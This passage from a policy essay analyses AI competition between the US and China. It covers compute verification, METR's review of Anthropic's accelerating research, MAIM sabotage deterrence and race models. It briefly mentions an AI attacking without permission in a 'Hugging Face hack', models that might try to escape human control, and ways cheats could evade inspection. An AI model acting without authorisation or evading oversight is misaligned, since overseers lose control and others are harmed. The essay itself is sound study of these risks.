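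So a Chinese developer may need its government's permission before it can place its strongest models abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy with state backing, and a government that promotes such releases could presumably also stop them. Beijing can't take back models people have already downloaded, though, and it in effect accepts this by exempting public technology. The rules are only a draft, so they are better evidence of the authority Beijing claims than of how it will use that authority.

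The American rule of 19 November affected companies that the United States doesn't govern. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so they didn't have to import them. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, explains that advanced AI chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely.

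If the sources are right, Washington can do more to slow Moonshot down than most of Moonshot's competitors can, because it can restrict the company's hardware. Moonshot must also answer to Beijing by law. It is hard to see how a developer in that position could be a pole. The hardware dependence is also a reason to doubt that China is fully a pole, since the Soviet Union did not build its missiles with parts that the United States could withhold.

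All three cases concern stopping or punishing a developer, which is easier than directing one. Both governments depend on companies to build frontier models, and a government that shut down its leading developers would give its rival the lead. Chatham House expects technology companies and militaries to depend increasingly on each other, which would also give the companies some leverage.

Companies also still make large decisions on their own. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both addressed the UN Security Council. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. A decision like that affects every rival, and no government had to approve it. But both men were there to ask governments for shared rules, which suggests they did not think their companies could agree on rules by themselves. President Trump,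 who was not keen on new rules, wrote the next day, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He meant the Department of Justice, which enforces the law on companies after they have broken it.

The number of poles therefore depends partly on how closely governments are involved. AI has two poles when governments use their powers, and the American one is much stronger. If governments leave developers alone, three to five companies make the decisions that everyone else has to plan around. A developer can move from one situation to the other within weeks, as happened to Anthropic.

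The strategy game *Intelligence Rising* provides some evidence of how the field would change in a crisis. Its players act as governments and AI companies racing to build very advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Players tended to form national blocs, with companies siding with their home governments. If real companies did the same, the field would become more bipolar when the stakes were highest.

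This is fairly weak evidence. It consists largely of what facilitators noticed, and 43 games with similar rules are much less informative than 43 independent crises. The roles may also have encouraged the result, because players who start the game as American or Chinese have an obvious way to choose sides. The players had no investors to satisfy and no employees who might resign over a military contract. The games also ended before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which a leading American developer went to court against its own government during a race with China.

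## Whether rivals can read each other's AI capabilities

However many poles the AI field has, each has to judge how strong the others are. The superpowers could assess each other's missiles and nuclear tests fairly well. Their satellites photographed the missiles, and air samples allowed President Truman to announce the first Soviet bomb test on 23 September 1949, 25 days after it took place.

The Cold War rivals were much worse at following each other's weapons research than at spotting finished weapons. In July 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. In AI, most of what a rival wants to know concerns research and software.

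Physical measurements also helped settle arguments about compliance. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar-looking but permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Any trained expert could check the reading. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, since researchers who try to reverse-engineer models cannot yet produce evidence about a model's dangers that all experts would accept.

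### Chips and data centres

Hardware is the easiest part of AI to observe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could presumably find many more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

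Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly because of their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. A government could also hide a large one under the sea or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that training on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea is feasible, though only in demanding conditions. Rivals would have the best chance of noticing during construction, by watching the ships that lay power cables and the few factories that can make the pressure vessels. A data centre in a mine would be much easier to maintain than one under the sea.

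Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show how they were being used, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one for customers. What a developer can train also depends on its methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Someone who knew a rival's compute exactly, but knew only that its methods had improved at a rate within that range, could misjudge what the rival could train by a factor of 20 after one year.

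### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. Investors had noticed DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, for about $5.6 million on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

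DeepSeek had published those figures in December, a month before the crash, and had explained that the cost covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Much of the surprise was therefore about public information that few people had read closely. DeepSeek was one of many Chinese developers and not an obvious one to watch, which fits Waltz's worry that governments with many rivals pay too little attention to each one.

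Outsiders could not tell how much of DeepSeek's success came from better methods and how much from chips it hadn't mentioned. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which could be true even if V3 needed only 2,048 chips. Satellites would have been little help. The V3 run needed about 2 megawatts, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about one kilowatt per chip, and satellite detection becomes reliable at about five times that level.

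DeepSeek also chose to publish R1's weights and a description of how it trained the model. If DeepSeek had kept R1 for its own use, rivals might not have learned of the model for months.

### Unreleased models and the pace of research

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they sell, and use them to speed up their own research. The most thorough outside look at this so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and reviewed data on staffing, compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

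METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

Public evidence alone would not have shown this acceleration clearly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models are consistent with a single jump when its Mythos model arrived and otherwise the same pace as before. But the company's internal models rule out that explanation. Well-informed people had guessed too low, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

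A majority of the evidence that METR found most informative is still secret, because Anthropic redacted it to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since knowing what speeds up its research might well help OpenAI or DeepSeek. The same reason hardly applied to missile counts, because knowing that the Soviet Union had about 1,600 silos did not help the Americans build better missiles.

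A company could give the same reason for removing evidence that was merely awkward, and readers could not tell the difference. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a public version can mislead without being false. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

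Developers may not know their own pace very well either. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Even in the autumn, after seeing the redacted evidence, both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain how to interpret it, and a rival that stole all of it would have had the same difficulty.

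### OpenAI's loss data

On 22 November, 17 days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published the kind of figures that developers usually keep to themselves. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. OpenAI reports the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, as the logarithm of perplexity. Perplexity is 2 if a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, and 4 if it always gives it one quarter.

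OpenAI released this figure for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare transparency from a closed developer and as evidence against the belief that pretraining had stopped improving.

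In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) accepts that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands. He argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this, and he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure. It may not be safer for rivals to know more about each other, and in one model of AI races it increases the risk.

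Perplexity has large gaps as a measure of AI capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period in later stages of training, where perplexity doesn't apply. A rival who tracked only perplexity would have thought OpenAI was making no progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers split text into pieces differently and train on different data.

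Outsiders can't repeat the measurement either, because OpenAI tested the models on its own code. In the Cold War, each superpower counted the other's launchers with its own satellites. OpenAI's figures are more like a superpower's published count of its own missiles, which is useful if the others believe it. Still, the figures show that a leading company can disclose more than its competitors do. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that Anthropic's equivalent scores are among the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment, though he has no inside information.

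### What checking compute could establish

Proposals for verifying an AI agreement mostly start with compute, because chips are physical and developers need many of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must confirm both that developers use their known data centres as they claim and that nobody has secret ones.

Suppose a developer declares that a data centre spent March training a certain model. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training to see if they get the same result. They could then work out how much computing the whole run should have needed and compare that with the electricity the site used. If the site used much more electricity than that computing required, this would suggest that the chips had also done something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the comparison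 fails if the building also houses other computers that use a lot of power, so it suggests keeping AI chips in separate data centres.

Baker and colleagues also describe chips that log their own activity and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Together, these methods could establish which model, data and code a developer used, and inspectors could then test that model. But many of these technologies don't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying need much less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Confirming that a developer stayed under a compute limit also does not show that its model is safe.

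Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about tracking new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If they didn't trust the monitoring there, they could have the power cut and check that it stayed off.

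Chips that are already hidden are harder to find, and the task gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s today and that satellites reliably find clusters of 10,000 or more. If methods improve threefold each year, then in about two years a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably could train the model just as quickly. If they improve sixtyfold each year, the top of Barnett's range, this would take less than seven months. An agreement would therefore probably have to limit research too, and Barnett doubts that governments would let rivals inspect secret research programmes or military data centres.

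Compute checks are also much weaker once a dangerous model exists. Training it may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even an honest government could not prove that it had deleted every copy, whereas inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch the other side destroy its missiles.

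### The arithmetic of watching

If each of n developers monitors all the others, there are n(n − 1) monitoring relationships, because A monitoring B is separate work from B monitoring A. A shared inspectorate that visits every developer needs only n.

| Developers | Each watches all the others | One shared inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 | 56 | 8 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |

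A shared inspectorate saves work only when there are more than two parties. With five, if every inspection took as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, mutual monitoring would take 220 weeks of work per round, while a shared inspectorate would need 55. Each developer would also have to open its files to only one outside team instead of four competitors, which probably matters more to them than the time saved.

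Relying on a single inspectorate removes the chance that another watcher will notice what the first one missed. If each of four rivals has an even chance of missing a violation, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it only about 6 percent of the time. A single inspectorate would have to catch about 94 percent of violations to match them. It might get close with much better access, but if it were careless or too friendly with the developers, no one else would be checking for violations.

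METR's pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are a partial precedent for a shared inspectorate. All five companies are American, so the pilot does not yet help Washington and Beijing assess each other's capabilities. The companies also keep considerable control. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, four of them let METR test internal models but could approve what non-public evidence it used.

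In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access", like that of the government supervisors who work inside some banks. He committed Anthropic to this whatever the others did. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The last objection seems the most serious, because banks can't withdraw their supervisors' access.

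Inspectors would need more than stronger legal powers. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Unlike INF inspectors, who knew what a banned missile was, AI inspectors would often have to rely on judgement, and Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if that judgement is opaque.

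### Companies compared with a secret state programme

AI capabilities are in some ways easier to observe when many companies are developing them. Companies sell their models, so anyone can test them, as the American government did with DeepSeek's. They also compete for the same engineers, who take what they know from one employer to the next. Rival developers understand what they are looking at better than most intelligence agencies would. Outsiders would learn much less about a state programme with no customers and with staff who can't resign and join a competitor.

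But secret programmes leak too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, later gave the Soviet Union details of the design. Barnett suggests that something similar could happen with AI, because so few researchers can advance the frontier that others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. A stop in publication is a weaker clue now, though, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

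The AI field is also open more because companies sell access to their models than because there are many companies. Outsiders could test a single company's models about as easily as those of any one of five, provided it had paying customers. More companies mean more informed observers, but also more developers to track, and people can easily overlook one, as happened with DeepSeek. Staff movement is also a limited source of information, since an engineer who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may reveal a lot to Anthropic without revealing anything to the Chinese government. That knowledge may also help Anthropic catch up with its rival as well as understand it.

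Rivals can probably judge the capabilities of a field of many companies more easily than those of a secret state programme, at least for products already on sale and the rough order of the leaders. The advantage is much smaller for unreleased models, where METR needed inside access to see the change of pace. It may also shrink as AI does more of the research and fewer people know about each breakthrough. If 100 people know about a breakthrough and each has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 percent. With only 10 people, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

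## Deterrence when several developers must be deterred

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected a government to threaten sabotage if it believed a rival was close to dangerous AI. Most of the debate about MAIM is framed around one American project and one Chinese one, but the actual field is much more complex.

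### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM starts from a fear of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that got it first and kept control might develop new weapons quickly enough to dominate everyone else. If the state lost control, the AI could endanger everyone, including the state's allies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals would see such a project as a threat to their survival, whatever its government promised.

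The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human researchers. Rivals who detected one would start with small, covert interference. If the project continued, they would attack it openly and eventually attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting small gives the other government a chance to back down.

Suppose a state gains G if its project succeeds and loses L if sabotage stops the project, and sabotage works with probability s. The state should back down if s × L is greater than (1 − s) × G. Threatening only the project is deterrence by denial. If superintelligence is worth 100 times what the project costs, such sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter the state. Threatening wider damage as well adds deterrence by punishment. If that damage would make L as large as G, a success rate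 above 50 percent is enough.

MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction less than its name suggests, because a state following MAIM attacks before its rival's project is finished instead of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. They aim to hold off a dangerous project for some years until governments can verify an agreement, which is a more modest goal than lasting peace.

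In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. This estimate applies to a simplified contest between two players, because Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker, while acknowledging that private companies make many of the key American decisions.

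### What the threat requires

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence and argues that MAIM fails several of them. The most important conditions are a threshold that rivals can see, targets they can reach, a threat the other side believes, and a victim that limits its retaliation. The paper gives Abecassis's own views, not the institute's.

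Abecassis doubts that an intelligence recursion is a workable threshold. The recursion might move too fast for rivals to respond, and developers could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Even the developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid.

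That answer works better for red lines that are vague than for ones that are hard to observe. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas METR was unsure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research even after seeing inside the company. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections before it can tell whether a rival has crossed the line. More projects make the problem worse because each needs its own monitoring, and each developer can defend a small step by pointing out that a competitor has already taken it.

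Frontier AI projects are large targets for sabotage. They depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the biggest data centres give off too much heat to move underground easily. They also describe security at most developers as remarkably lax. But Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a project, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model and repair or replace equipment. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects and both carry on more slowly. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

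Delay is worth even less when there are several developers. If China set the leading American company back by six months and the next company was one month behind, the United States would reach the threshold only one month later. China would have to delay all the leaders to gain the full six months. If sabotage had a 90 percent chance of stopping each of five projects, and the results were independent, it would stop all five only 59 percent of the time. The results wouldn't be fully independent, because the companies share suppliers and sometimes data centres. A saboteur could target what they share, but disrupting something the whole industry needs would look much more like an attack on the American economy.

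The other side also has to believe the threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would face growing pressure and have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Their reply is fair, but much of the extra pressure comes from the threat of punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate. A threat to attack five companies is also harder to believe than a threat to attack one, because each attack would add another risk of war.

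If the victim retaliates without limit, sabotage leads to the war everyone wanted to avoid. When there are only two rivals, the victim can usually guess who was responsible. In a chapter on deterring such attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), RAND's Karl Mueller argues that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that quieter attacks might stay secret.

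Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out. That is true until an attack happens and the victim has to decide whom to punish. After a covert attack on an American data centre, China would be a suspect, but so would Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason to use sabotage because it can't compete in AI. Mueller also mentions attacks by AI companies on their commercial rivals. The attacker could also be an AI acting without permission, as the Hugging Face hack showed. With that many suspects, a government might hesitate or retaliate against the wrong country.

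### Vulnerability or resilience

The RAND critics worry mainly that MAIM would make both sides nervous. Each would search the other's research for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because of a misunderstanding. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr prefers a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its own infrastructure harder to destroy.

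Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would still be frightened and badly informed, and might attack with no agreed smaller steps to take first. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but preparing to sabotage a rival can add to it, particularly if the rival finds the preparations.

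MAIM and resilience call for opposite approaches to AI infrastructure. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres far from critical civilian and military sites, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity. Mazarr wants companies to hide, disperse and protect their facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

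A field with several developers tends to be more resilient to attack. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is already hard to attack effectively because it is large and varied. He adds that making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult both physically and politically, because much of it belongs to several private companies. MAIM would be easier to maintain if each country had one large, exposed project.

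Much also depends on how suddenly one developer could pull ahead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country total dominance. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic makes a sudden jump somewhat easier to imagine, but Anthropic's main American competitors have roughly kept up so far.

### Which project to threaten

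If China threatened only the leading American developer, a company could avoid the threat by staying just behind or by hiding its progress. The lead can also change within months. Sabotaging the leader would help its competitors, and the next company to take the lead might be less careful.

Another option is to threaten to attack every American developer if any of them crosses the threshold. This would give the companies a reason to watch each other, but a company that stopped its research could still lose its data centres because a competitor had carried on. Deterrence requires a promise of safety as well as a threat, since a developer has little reason to stop unless it expects stopping to protect it. That promise is simple to make when two states each have one project, but a state can't promise a company much safety if it plans to attack shared infrastructure because of what another company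 does.

Threatening any project that starts a recursion, whoever runs it, would be the fairest policy but also the most demanding, because China would have to monitor research inside every leading American company, and the United States would have to do the same for more than a dozen Chinese ones. In practice, each government would probably concentrate on the few companies that worried it most, and might miss one that advanced unexpectedly, as DeepSeek did.

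### When the threat falls on a government but a company decides

China can threaten the United States, but a company, not the government, runs the project that China wants to stop, and that company may hardly feel the threat.

In a hypothetical case, a company has an even chance of gaining $100 billion from a breakthrough or losing $20 billion because sabotage stops its project. Its expected profit is half of 100 minus half of 20, or $40 billion, so it goes ahead. If the sabotage would also start a conflict that cost the rest of the country $500 billion, the expected cost to everyone else is $250 billion. China's threat of sabotage would then give the country a very good reason to stop the project, but the company would still expect to profit by continuing. To stop it, the government would have to forbid the project or impose an expected penalty of more than $40 billion for continuing.

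A government might not want to restrain its own AI developers. Abecassis suggests that because private firms are driving AI, governments may let them race towards superintelligence for fear that any intervention would ruin their chance of winning. A government that forbade only one company's project would help that company's competitors, so it would probably have to restrain them all at once. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the US government can punish a developer without getting what it wants.

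Delaney is probably right to expect the American government to take more control if China starts to sabotage projects. But a threat of sabotage is supposed to work without being carried out, so if the government takes control only after the first attack, deterrence has already failed once.

American threats against China may work better because, according to Mueller, China's AI industry is more centrally controlled. Beijing could more easily order a company to comply. Mueller also thinks Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by an American company. That doubt might make them less afraid of American domination, but it would give them more reason to fear that nobody controlled the AGI.

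### Who bears the cost of acting

When several states fear the same project, each would prefer that another take the risk of stopping it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. In the 1930s, France, Britain and the Soviet Union each preferred that another state take the risk of stopping Germany.

In the simplest version, every state loses B if a dangerous project succeeds, and any one of them can stop it for certain at a loss of C, which includes the risk of retaliation. Let C be half of B. If there is only one such state, it will always act, because losing C is better than losing B.

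With n enforcers, each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose they are all alike, can't agree on who should go first, and each hold back with probability q. A state that acts pays C. A state that holds back loses B only if all n − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). Neither choice can be better than the other, because if one were, every state would make it. The two costs must therefore be equal:

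q^(n−1) × B = C, so q^(n−1) = C/B = 1/2.

Adding enforcers makes it less likely that any of them will act, because each relies more on the others. With two enforcers, the chance q that each holds back is 1/2, so the chance that both do is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. With five, q is the fourth root of 1/2, or about 0.84, and the chance that all five hold back is q^5, or about 0.42. For n enforcers, the chance that all hold back is (1/2)^(n/(n−1)), which rises towards 1/2 as n grows.

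The result reverses if enforcers don't take each other into account. If each of n enforcers acts with a fixed probability of 1/2, whatever the others do, the chance that nobody acts is (1/2)^n, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Enforcers | Chance that each one acts, if it relies on the others | Chance that nobody acts, if each relies on the others | Chance that nobody acts, if each has a fixed 50% chance of acting |
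|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 3% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 0.1% |

For open attacks, the volunteer's dilemma describes governments better than the fixed-probability model does. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres would be an enormous decision, and any government considering it would ask whether someone else might do it first. France's policy towards Germany changed with what it expected from Britain, and the fixed-probability model rules out this kind of dependence.

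Covert sabotage is closer to the fixed-probability model. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it as part of their job. They may not know what other countries' agencies are doing. C can also be small for covert action, which matters even in the volunteer's dilemma. If C is a tenth of B instead of half, the chance that none of five enforcers acts falls from 42 percent to about 6 percent.

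The derivation also assumes that governments can't agree on a volunteer, though in practice they can talk to each other. If five states agreed in advance which of them would act, and trusted it to do so, the chance of inaction would return to zero. But the model also assumes that one attack ends the danger, which is too optimistic. If sabotage only delays development, the volunteer has to attack repeatedly and bear the consequences each time.

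A large group of enforcers may ignore a real threat if each relies on the others to act. If they act independently, adding enforcers would lead to more needless attacks. For example, if each of five states watched five harmless projects and had a 1 percent chance a year of wrongly deciding to attack any given one, the chance of at least one needless attack would be 22 percent a year.

There are probably far fewer enforcers than developers. OpenAI could not lawfully sabotage Google, and few governments could seriously damage an American project and would risk doing so. China and Russia are the obvious candidates. With only those two, the chance that neither acts would be about 25 percent if a government would lose half as much by carrying out the sabotage as it would if nobody did. For now, having several developers adds more to the difficulty of choosing and reaching a target than to the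 temptation for governments to wait for each other.

### Whether an AI race could lead to war

A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent advantage might start a war to prevent it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several other ways racing could make war more likely. AI is hard to count and its effects on military strength are hard to judge, so both sides in a crisis might believe they would win. Faster automated warfare would give leaders less time to think, and a state that was falling behind might let AI make some decisions about nuclear weapons. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

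They also give two reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. The first reason has probably weakened since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. The second is stronger, though Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

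China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy their work, and try to make better use of it. Sabotage would then destroy something China hoped to copy. If there were several American developers, China would have more of them to copy from and a better chance that at least one had poor security.

In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely destroy or defend against another's nuclear forces. A state with decoys, hidden weapons and disconnected command systems could still retaliate. If he is right, China and the United States have much less to fear from each other's AI than MAIM assumes, and much less reason to start a war over it. But leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller points out, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent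 could still attack.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when nobody knows what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because it makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but competition gives developers reasons to be secretive, as Anthropic's redactions showed. A fast, secret race would leave rivals uncertain about each other's capabilities while still leading them to cut corners.

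RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war to be low. It finds that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. MAIM focuses on the second case, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader.

The number of developers affects these two cases differently. If an American company reached AGI first, the United States would have to stop every capable Chinese developer to keep a national monopoly, and destroying only one would achieve very little. That should make an attack less tempting, but any attack would have to be much larger. To prevent a monopoly, China would have to stop several American companies of similar strength.

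The US and Chinese governments may not be in a full race yet. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and point out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Washington's November rule on overseas data centres went in the opposite direction. Rendall and colleagues worry that constant talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

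Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military power, but he notes that companies influence beliefs about this more than the government does. Companies attract investors by promising dramatic results, and when several compete for the same money, each has a reason to promise more than its rivals. Chinese leaders might plan for the boldest promise even if no American official believed it.

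## Whether each extra developer makes a race more dangerous

An AI race can end in disaster without sabotage or war if a developer skimps on safety to finish first. Several mathematical models describe this temptation, and their results differ on whether more competitors make it worse. The models are far too simple to forecast the real risk, but they show which assumptions lead to which result.

### When only the winner can cause a disaster

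The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' AIs can do no harm, because the race is over.

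A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which helps a lot if capabilities differ by at most 1 but much less if they can differ by 4.

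For each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and his co-authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

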